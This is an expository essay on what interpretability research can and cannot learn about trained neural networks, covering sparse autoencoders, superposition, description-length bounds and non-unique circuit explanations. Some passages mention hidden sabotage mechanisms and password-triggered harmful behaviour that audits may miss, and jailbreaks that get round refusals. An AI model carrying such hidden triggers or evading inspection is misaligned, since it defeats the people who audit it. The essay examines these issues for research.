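# The Limits of Interpretability: What Cannot Be Known About a Trained Neural Network

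## What can be observed in a neural network, and what has to be inferred?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers design the program's layout and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, adjusting them in many small steps until the outputs on example data score well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network produces its outputs, using its internals as well as its behaviour. Researchers hope to use it to learn which algorithm a network runs, how the network will act in untested situations, and whether it contains anything harmful.

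### Complete access

In one sense, a trained neural network is entirely observable. Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, listed the field's advantages over neuroscience in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist records some neurons, with noise, for a limited set of stimuli, while an interpretability researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise and study the same unchanged neurons again later. Neuroscientists are still mapping which brain cells connect to which, and a finished map would not show how strong the connections are. In an artificial network, those strengths are stored in a file. Researchers can also delete a neuron, set it to a chosen value or change a single connection. Because networks can be copied exactly, other laboratories can check claims about the same neuron.

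Yet people still call these networks black boxes, and *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022) draws this contrast explicitly. Only those who hold the weights have this access, while someone who uses a company's model through a website sees only inputs and outputs. Having access to the weights is compatible with calling the network a black box. The weights determine the output for a given input, but finding that output requires only running the network, not interpreting it. The disputed questions are of a different kind, which is easier to identify once we know what the numbers are.

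### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The program cuts a text such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every position. Attention adds a weighted mix of information from other positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "France" and "capital". A component called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position's vector separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors entering layer $\ell$, and one leaves out a rescaling step,

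$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the program turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, with "Paris" presumably near the top. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The weights stay fixed while the network processes text, but the activations, the numbers that its units take for a given input, change with every text. *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page from Bau Lab, gives a small example in which activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 arrive at a layer of three neurons. One neuron has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so it computes $0.34 \times 0.2 - 0.02 \times 0.4 + 1.01 \times 0.6 \approx 0.67$. The other two compute 1.57 and −3.02, and a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero then changes −3.02 to 0. A large model does an enormous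 number of such sums for each token, and a researcher can save every intermediate result.

### Attaching labels to numbers

The number 0.67 comes without a label. Much of interpretability's vocabulary consists of proposals for supplying one.

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that researchers take the network to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates "direction" with a network of three neurons. If their average activations over many texts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, the line from zero through that point is a candidate cat direction. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations, for instance by measuring how far they point along such a line. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers' use of "feature" for both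 the internal item (the direction) and what it stands for (cats). Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. The distinction matters here because researchers can record a vehicle but have to infer its content.

Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, which would be simpler than directions, but found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having unrelated features share them. In the blog's toy version, neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but a thousand neurons form 499,500. Sharing also causes interference, because a text about a cat on a chair activates all three neurons and so looks like bread as well. This kind of sharing works only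 when few features are present at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, partly because neurons can come to respond to several things even in networks with more neurons than they need.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to try to separate features that share neurons. It is trained to rebuild activations from a few active features, so that $h \approx Dz$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, the columns of $D$ are feature directions, and $z$ holds the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that make its entry in $z$ large.

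A circuit is a part of the network that researchers believe produces a given behaviour, such as a few units called attention heads and the connections between them. Researchers test this belief with interventions. They set an internal value to zero, replace it with the value from another input, or add a feature's direction to the activations, and see how the output changes.

### "This unit detects X"

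In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a label that fits a neuron on one collection of text can fail on another. They ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT, an early Google language model, and looked at the sentences that gave a chosen neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggests the label "song titles". On sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top examples opened with a date and concerned a football stadium, the Battle of Britain and a record contract. In novels, the top examples had characters pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Across four collections of text, the 25 neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 patterns each. They also found that directions picked at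 random looked just as meaningful as neurons did.

We know from the recordings that neuron 221 took those values on those sentences. Saying that it "detects song titles" requires several assumptions. The Quora questions must represent everything else the model might process. The neuron must respond to song titles themselves, not to something that accompanies them, such as the form of the question. It must also activate whenever song titles appear, and later computation must use its value. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes the same problem with images. A neuron that seems to detect dog heads may be detecting an ear or the way fur parts, and the researcher has no list of possible functions to test against one another.

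BERT is an old model, and single neurons are a poor choice of unit. SAE features do better, though some of them fail on one of the same assumptions. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and had another language model write new sentences resembling the ones that activated each feature, such as more sentences about watermelons for a watermelon feature. Most features scored well. But of 1,347 features that had scored high for readability, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new sentences, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the sentences did not explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know which sentences had failed to activate the feature, rated 79% of those sentences indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for text that had activated it. The 6% failure rate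 is modest, but it may understate the problem, because the team had first set aside about four fifths of the features it sampled, including those that activated too rarely to supply enough examples.

Being able to decode a value from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer produces refusal, because something else encoded in an earlier layer could drive both the activations and the refusals. If altering the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that this alteration has a causal effect on the prompts tested. This does not show that the layer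 is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusals).

Joshi and colleagues rank a third kind of claim as harder than these two, namely claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt if something inside the network had been different. They regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a fully specified change to the activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with that change. Claims about a concept, such as "had the model treated the request as harmful", are harder to verify because someone must first decide which change to the activations corresponds to the concept.

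Even a sound causal result does not establish what the altered part does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a parallel in zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Briefly silencing one song area of the brain stops the bird singing at once, but permanently damaging that area causes only a temporary loss of song, because the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a transformer, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's own contribution with the reaction of everything after it.

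### What people want and no recording contains

A network's weights and architecture are already a complete program, so in a sense the algorithm is available to read. But people want a shorter description, like "find the country, look up its capital, output that", and assurance that the network really works that way. Matching outputs can't provide that assurance, because two networks can give the same outputs while one relies on a shortcut and the other on a more robust method. A description that correctly traces one pathway can also miss others doing the same job.

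A full list of features can't be read directly from the network either, because nothing in the activations marks where one feature ends and the next begins. The designer of an SAE sets the maximum number of features, and changing the settings gives a finer or coarser list. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true list. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the real level, and networks may likewise have no single correct level of description. If so, the lack of a definitive list isn't a gap in our knowledge, and researchers should choose a decomposition that suits their purpose. Readable features have also so far failed to capture some of the network's activity, which Olah has called "dark matter".

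Anyone with the weights can run a network on any given input, but there are too many possible inputs to run them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of twenty tokens. A statement about the network's behaviour on all of them has to rest on reasoning about the weights, or on an assumption that the untested texts resemble the tested ones.

Inferring a network's beliefs or aims from its activations requires a theory of what counts as a belief or an aim. Probes can often classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and some researchers have described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied, in work that Williams and colleagues discuss, that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour in a way that fits its content. Content alone also doesn't distinguish a belief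 from an aim, since believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire.

Last, people want to know that a model lacks something, such as a hidden mechanism for sabotage. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is missing, which is one reason Barez and colleagues give for looking inside. But when a search of the internals finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the mechanism if it existed.

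### Four sources of limits

The evidence may fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet reveals it at once. Similarly, more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour.

A question about a network may have a definite answer that would take too much computation to find. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. The question of which smallest group of heads suffices for a behaviour has a definite answer once the prompts and the standard for sufficiency are fixed, but trying every group would take $2^{144}$ tests, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

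A researcher may have checked the answer on some inputs only, as with neuron 221 and the Quora questions.

Or the answer may not fit into a description that a person can use. A printout of the weights is accurate, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. A shorter account may leave out too much, or may need concepts that people have no words for. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may compute with units of information that have no natural human description.

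Several of these limits can affect the same claim, and they call for different remedies. Running neuron 221 on more kinds of text helps, but weighing the filings a thousand more times does not. A faster computer helps with the attention heads, though not nearly enough, and does not shorten a long description.

### Three strengths of "cannot"

Philosophers discuss such limits as "opacity." *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about the process. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, similarly distinguishes systems that analysts do not understand from systems that they cannot understand. For interpretability, it helps to separate three senses of "cannot."

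A claim that no method can do something covers methods not yet invented, so it needs a proof or a general argument, and it must state what evidence the methods may use. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, scrambling any autoencoder's internal coordinates with a reversible operation, then unscrambling them before the output, leaves the reconstructed activations unchanged. So no method that uses reconstruction error alone can identify the right coordinates. This proof no longer applies if a method also uses other evidence, such as a preference for sparse features or the results of interventions, although the ambiguity may remain for other reasons.

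The figure of $2^{144}$ rules out trying every group of heads, but a cleverer search might need far fewer tests. To establish that "no affordable method can," someone has to show that every method needs a comparable amount of computation. What counts as affordable also changes with the budget and the price of computing.

A claim that present methods do not reveal something is a claim about today's tools. The finding of 82 unreliable features is an example. It concerns one way of training SAEs on one model, and a better method may not have the same fault.

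Writers on both sides blur the distinction between opacity in practice and opacity in principle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates the two, tracing opacity in practice to the number of weights and connections, but attributes both to virtually all systems trained on large datasets. Its reason for claiming opacity in principle is that such systems form their own models of patterns in the data. That explains why nobody understands a network when its training ends, but not why nobody could come to understand it later. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, describe incomplete explanations, poor scaling and unreliable control as open challenges and "not fundamental barriers", and point to current research on each. That research is a reason for hope, but it does not show that no barrier exists, and for some questions about networks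 there are proofs that one does.

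## How much of a network can a readable description express?

One of these proofs uses only counting. A description of $k$ bits is one of $2^k$ possible strings of zeros and ones, so descriptions of that length can distinguish at most $2^k$ networks. Suppose someone tosses a coin $n$ times and trains a network to memorise the results. Each of the $2^n$ possible sequences requires a network that behaves differently. If $n$ is 20 and $k$ is 10, there are about a million possible networks and only 1,024 descriptions, so at least 99.9% of the networks have no complete 10-bit description.

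A particular network can be an exception. If all twenty tosses came up heads, "twenty heads" describes the results in full. But for any fixed language, the chance that $n$ random bits can be described in $n - 30$ bits or fewer is below one in 500 million.

### How many bits a network can memorise

To apply the argument to language models, we need to know how much random data they can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small transformers on tokens drawn at random, which contain no patterns to generalise from. They counted data as memorised to the extent that having the model makes the data easier to compress:

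$$\text{mem} = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\theta).$$

Here $H(X)$ is the number of bits needed to write out the dataset $X$, and $H(X \mid \hat\theta)$ is the number needed by someone who already has the trained model $\hat\theta$. The researchers estimated the second number from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens, then enlarged the dataset until memorisation stopped rising. Across sixteen combinations of depth and width, memorisation levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit weights and 3.83 for models with 32-bit weights, and their headline figure is 3.6 bits per parameter.

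The bound follows from this way of measuring. Suppose a description of $k$ bits is enough to rebuild the model's predictions. Then someone could transmit the dataset by sending the description followed by the compressed data, using $k + H(X) - \text{mem}$ bits in total. No code can shorten random data on average, so this total must be at least $H(X)$, and therefore $k \geq \text{mem}$.

The largest model in this capacity experiment had 6.86 million parameters and, with 16-bit weights, stored about 25 million bits. At eight bits per character and 3,000 characters per page, a full description would take about a thousand pages. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a description of a model with 8 billion parameters would take 1.2 million pages, but that extrapolates the measurement by a factor of more than a thousand.

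The constant also depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from the facts they can recall, reports an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the method of Morris and colleagues but has transformers memorise random labels, and the result is only about 0.8 bits. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the description of the 8-billion-parameter model would fill more than 250,000 pages.

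Useful models are trained on data with patterns in it, unlike coin tosses. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full, then began replacing them with general patterns. Those patterns may have short descriptions, since a model that can add doesn't need a list of sums. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, and we can't tell from a model's capacity how much of its contents is arbitrary.

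### Exact and approximate explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns this reasoning into a theory of explanation. Rao treats the network as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function $g$ that approximates it. The complexity $K(g)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $g$. The central theorem is that, for some constant $c$ that depends only on the programming language,

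$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x.$$

If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for $g$ would then also compute $f$, so the shortest program for $f$ could not be longer.

A description that is wrong on at least one input may still be right on almost all of them. Imagine a network that follows a simple rule on nearly all of the roughly $10^{94}$ texts of twenty tokens. On a million texts, picked at random, it does the opposite. Listing the exceptions takes nearly 300 million bits, so no short description is exact. But a description that gives only the rule is wrong on just one text in $10^{88}$. Whether that's good enough depends on what the exceptions are. If they are passwords that unlock harmful behaviour, the description has almost no error on average but omits what a safety researcher most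 wants to know. Rao therefore defines average and worst-case error separately.

Rao then concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations people can read and negligible error. The theorem above supports this if "negligible" means no error on any input. If it means little error on typical inputs, the theorem doesn't settle the question, and the answer will differ between networks. Rao calls a function compressible with exponent $\alpha$ if descriptions of about $\delta^{-\alpha}$ bits can bring the error down to $\delta$. Halving the error then doubles the length of the description if $\alpha = 1$ and multiplies it by about a thousand if $\alpha = 10$. Someone would have to measure $\alpha$ for a particular language model to know how quickly the length grows.

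For smooth functions, Rao derives a description length that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The description in that proof is a table that divides the input space into small cells and gives one value for each. With ten divisions per dimension, the table has a thousand cells in three dimensions and $10^{100}$ in a hundred. A function that depends on only one of the hundred dimensions needs only ten entries. Rao also offers a lower bound, but it can't hold for every smooth function, because a constant function can be described exactly in a few words.

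Given the theorem, an explanation can cover only some of the inputs, or it can be long. An account of how a network recalls capital cities need not mention chess, and Rao argues that such local explanations can be much simpler than global ones. A long explanation can also be easy to understand. Rao equates $K$ with the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but this seems wrong to me as a general rule. Compressing a program usually makes it harder to read, and a telephone directory is easy to read despite its length.

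The counting argument rules out a complete account that a person could absorb, but it allows for a vast reference work with readable entries, which people could consult as they would a directory.

### Features too rare to find

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were an attempt to list a network's features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah argued that SAEs might never find most of them. Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million features on a version of its model Claude, and some of those features represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in those neighbourhoods. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would imply at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He called the missing features "dark matter" and suggested that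 many might be "effectively unobservable". The team asked readers to treat these notes like remarks at a lab meeting.

An SAE can miss a rare concept because its training data contains too few examples. Suppose a concept comes up once in $10^{10}$ tokens, and researchers train an SAE on $10^9$ tokens. The concept is then expected to appear $10^9 / 10^{10} = 0.1$ times, with about a 10% chance of appearing at all. An SAE cannot learn a feature from no examples, and one example is unlikely to be enough. To expect a hundred examples, the researchers would need $10^{12}$ tokens. The language model itself is trained on far more text, and the same concept would come up about 1,500 times in the 15 trillion tokens used to train an 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention.

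This limit comes from the resources required. Researchers could train an SAE on as much text as the model was trained on, but the SAE would also have to be huge. If each feature takes 4,096 numbers to read from the activations and another 4,096 to write back, 1.3 billion features take about ten trillion numbers, over a thousand times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model contains. Olah left open whether someone would find a much more efficient method. Researchers can also deliberately collect text about a particular concept, such as San Francisco coffee shops, but that only helps with concepts they have thought of.

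Claude may know about this shop without having a feature for it. A model might pick out the shop by combining features for coffee, a neighbourhood and a word in the shop's name. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report something similar for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If models represent shops the same way, the list of features could be much shorter than Olah feared, but the facts would still take up just as many bits, stored in the connections between features.

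### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

Researchers also use "dark matter" to mean the difference between a network's activations and an SAE's reconstruction of them, which they can measure directly. If this error consisted only of rare features, wider SAEs should keep reducing it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found signs that some of it consists of something else.

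They took about 247,000 activations from text and tried to predict the SAE's error from the activation with a linear map, which multiplies the activation by one fixed matrix. The map accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict. The errors therefore followed a pattern, and larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

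The part of the error that the linear map could not predict is more troubling. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider by orders of magnitude, when the number of features active at once was fixed. Allowing more active features reduced it, but made the description of each activation longer. When the team trained new SAEs on this remainder, the reconstructions were worse and the features less readable than when they trained SAEs on the predictable part. The remainder also damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it was not harmless noise.

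Engels and colleagues extrapolated that widening SAEs would not remove this error. Their conclusion applies to SAEs from 2024, and they reduced the error by also using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers. Some of the error may come from features that don't fit on a single line, such as the circular ones Engels had earlier found in two language models. An SAE that represents each feature as one direction can't compactly express a circle.

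### Reading the neurons directly

Reconstruction error arises because an SAE is a stand-in for the network, so anyone who could read the network's own neurons would avoid it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), an essay he labels a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that people can read those neurons. He challenges evidence that he had helped to produce and that had persuaded much of the field to turn from neurons to SAEs.

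The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables too, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because a vague enough phrase can cover any two things after the fact, while "V shape" also sorts images that nobody had in mind when the puzzle arose.

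A second example came from a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, and they inferred that the network stored "car" in a combination of these neurons that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure they had proposed.

He proposes recursive generalisation in place of superposition. In this account, a neuron grows offshoots during training, each related to what was there before. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the combination arbitrary.

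The two hypotheses predict different results when neurons are scarce. Under superposition, a small network should use the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones instead had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. He also reports that changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, made 99–100% of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. This is better evidence against superposition than a new interpretation of any individual neuron, although it comes from image models and depends on judgements of what counts as easy to interpret.

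For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open model. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In a footnote, he warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

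In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found that only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, were interpretable. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70% have one main meaning. Since the network has not changed, all of that increase comes from better tools and a different standard of what counts as interpretable, but the figures don't show how much is due to each.

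### Tests of the neuron descriptions

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict anything. The team used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model in the same family. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers each time it ran, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of what neurons do, at least on average, therefore happens when they activate strongly. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others, though the team acknowledges that some neurons really do have unrelated roles.

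AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to judge whether a neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy test. If a neuron activates strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge has the same error rate on those passages as on the rest, fewer than 2% of the passages the judge flags will strongly activate the neuron. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. That is impressive for a few sentences of English, but the test covered one neuron at a time, and the remaining errors could add up across many neurons replaced at once.

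Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" when it activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the network Cammarata used as an example and found curve detectors that can't be identified by examining neurons one at a time. Readable features can be spread across several neurons even when individual neurons are also readable, so a high score for neurons doesn't mean the list of features is complete.

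Superposition can also occur outside neurons. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the superposition hypothesis from the observation that single neurons respond to several things. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters and found that the vectors for different tokens overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable in these layers, because vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens and a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles. Cammarata could be right about neurons even if directions overlap in the vectors that pass between layers.

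### From readable parts to a readable network

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its example neurons still seem to him to have more than one meaning. The companion paper partly answers this objection, because a description that predicts a neuron's effects is useful whether or not it names one concept.

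His other objection applies even if every neuron has a perfect label. Hindustan Times reports his worry that a neuron for pointed objects might combine with one for socks as part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately silly, but the number of combinations is a real problem. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and most behaviour involves far more than two neurons.

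Counting bits gives a rough estimate of how much the labels leave out. Ten words for each neuron of GPT-2 XL come to about 150 million bits. The model has about 1.5 billion parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it could store 5.4 billion bits, and the labels could hold less than 3% of that. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the share would be about 12%. Much of what the model stores may be trivia that nobody needs to read, but even a complete set of labels is far from a complete description because it leaves out the weights that connect the neurons.

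Cammarata expects the connections to help, because he sees interpretability as like a crossword, in which each solved entry constrains its neighbours. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. He also raises the idea that this might be most of what the field needs, but calls it highly speculative.

All of these hopes depend on what Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call the "principle of explanatory optimism" in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). This is the conjecture that people can understand the important parts of a network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field cannot succeed unless it is true. Language models offer some support for it because they learn from text that people wrote, and people already draw many of the distinctions that help the models predict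 that text. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a feeling with no name in English that is still easy to recognise, the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative.

However, training does not select for this. It rewards accurate predictions whether or not anyone has a concept for what produces them, and the error that Engels and colleagues could not turn into readable features may be something nobody has a concept for. Which activations matter also depends on the purpose. The weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hardly matter for predicting ordinary text. But someone looking for a mechanism that operates once in a billion tokens can't discard them, because they could include that mechanism, and removing it would barely change an average over ordinary text.

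## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

Several different explanations of a network can be short, readable and correct about everything a researcher checks. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one setting of its parameters fits the data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria.

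Two different descriptions of the same machine can both be true, such as "it adds two numbers" and "it adds the last digits, then carries". Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Two ways to look for an explanation

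Their main example is XOR, a function of two bits that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes whether at least one bit is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Another computes whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second bit is 1, then outputs 1 if either is true.

| Input | OR | AND | First only | Second only | XOR |
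|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms give the same output on each of the four inputs, so researchers can't tell from a network's outputs which one it uses. They have to look inside the network, and they do so in one of two orders.

Some find a circuit first and then interpret it. They remove everything outside the circuit and measure the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit $S$ and the full network $g$ disagree:

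$$\text{error} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = g(x_i)].$$

They then give each neuron in the circuit a meaning, such as "high when at least one bit is 1". The interpretation is consistent if the meanings follow from one another as the algorithm requires. For example, when the neurons labelled OR and AND represent 1 and 0, the neuron labelled XOR must represent 1.

Others propose an algorithm first and then look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They test these neurons with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input, save the neurons' activations, and paste them into a run on another input. Suppose some neurons are meant to hold the value of OR. On the input 0, 0, both OR and AND are 0, and the algorithm outputs 0. If a researcher replaces the value of OR with its value from the input 1, 0, the algorithm has OR = 1 and AND = 0,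 so it outputs 1. If the neurons do hold OR, the network should also output 1 when their activations are swapped in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to try every circuit, and 85 had zero error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a system of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also started with algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto the network. They tested only two this way, although they list 56 formulas of the permitted depth that compute XOR. Leaving out redundant versions, they found 159 mappings that scored 100% on interchange intervention accuracy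 (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. They therefore aren't necessarily 85 rival explanations. The perfect scores for both algorithms are more troubling, because the researcher wanted to know which one the network runs.

As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the team had too many candidates to check and skipped the circuits that used most of the network.

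But the number of explanations fell when the team trained networks of a fixed size to compute more logic gates at once. The drop continued up to about four gates, after which the number did not change significantly. This may be because a network with more to compute has less spare capacity to fit an alternative. A language model is far larger than these networks and also has far more to do, so we can't tell from the toy results which effect would be stronger in it.

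The team also tested a larger network, a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons and a few narrow layers at the end. In the narrow layers alone they found 3,209 valid circuits, each of which becomes a working circuit for the whole classifier when combined with all the earlier layers. So realistic data and a larger network don't guarantee a unique circuit, although the team counted circuits only in a part with one more input than the XOR network.

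### Redundant paths

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a much simpler example of how this can happen. Neurons A and B both copy a single input bit, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's output on both possible inputs, as does a circuit containing only B or one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both neurons but gives no reason to choose A over B, since swapping them doesn't change the network.

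Philosophers call this overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough alone. More interventions can resolve the ambiguity. If a researcher forces A to be 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Forcing B rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both neurons.

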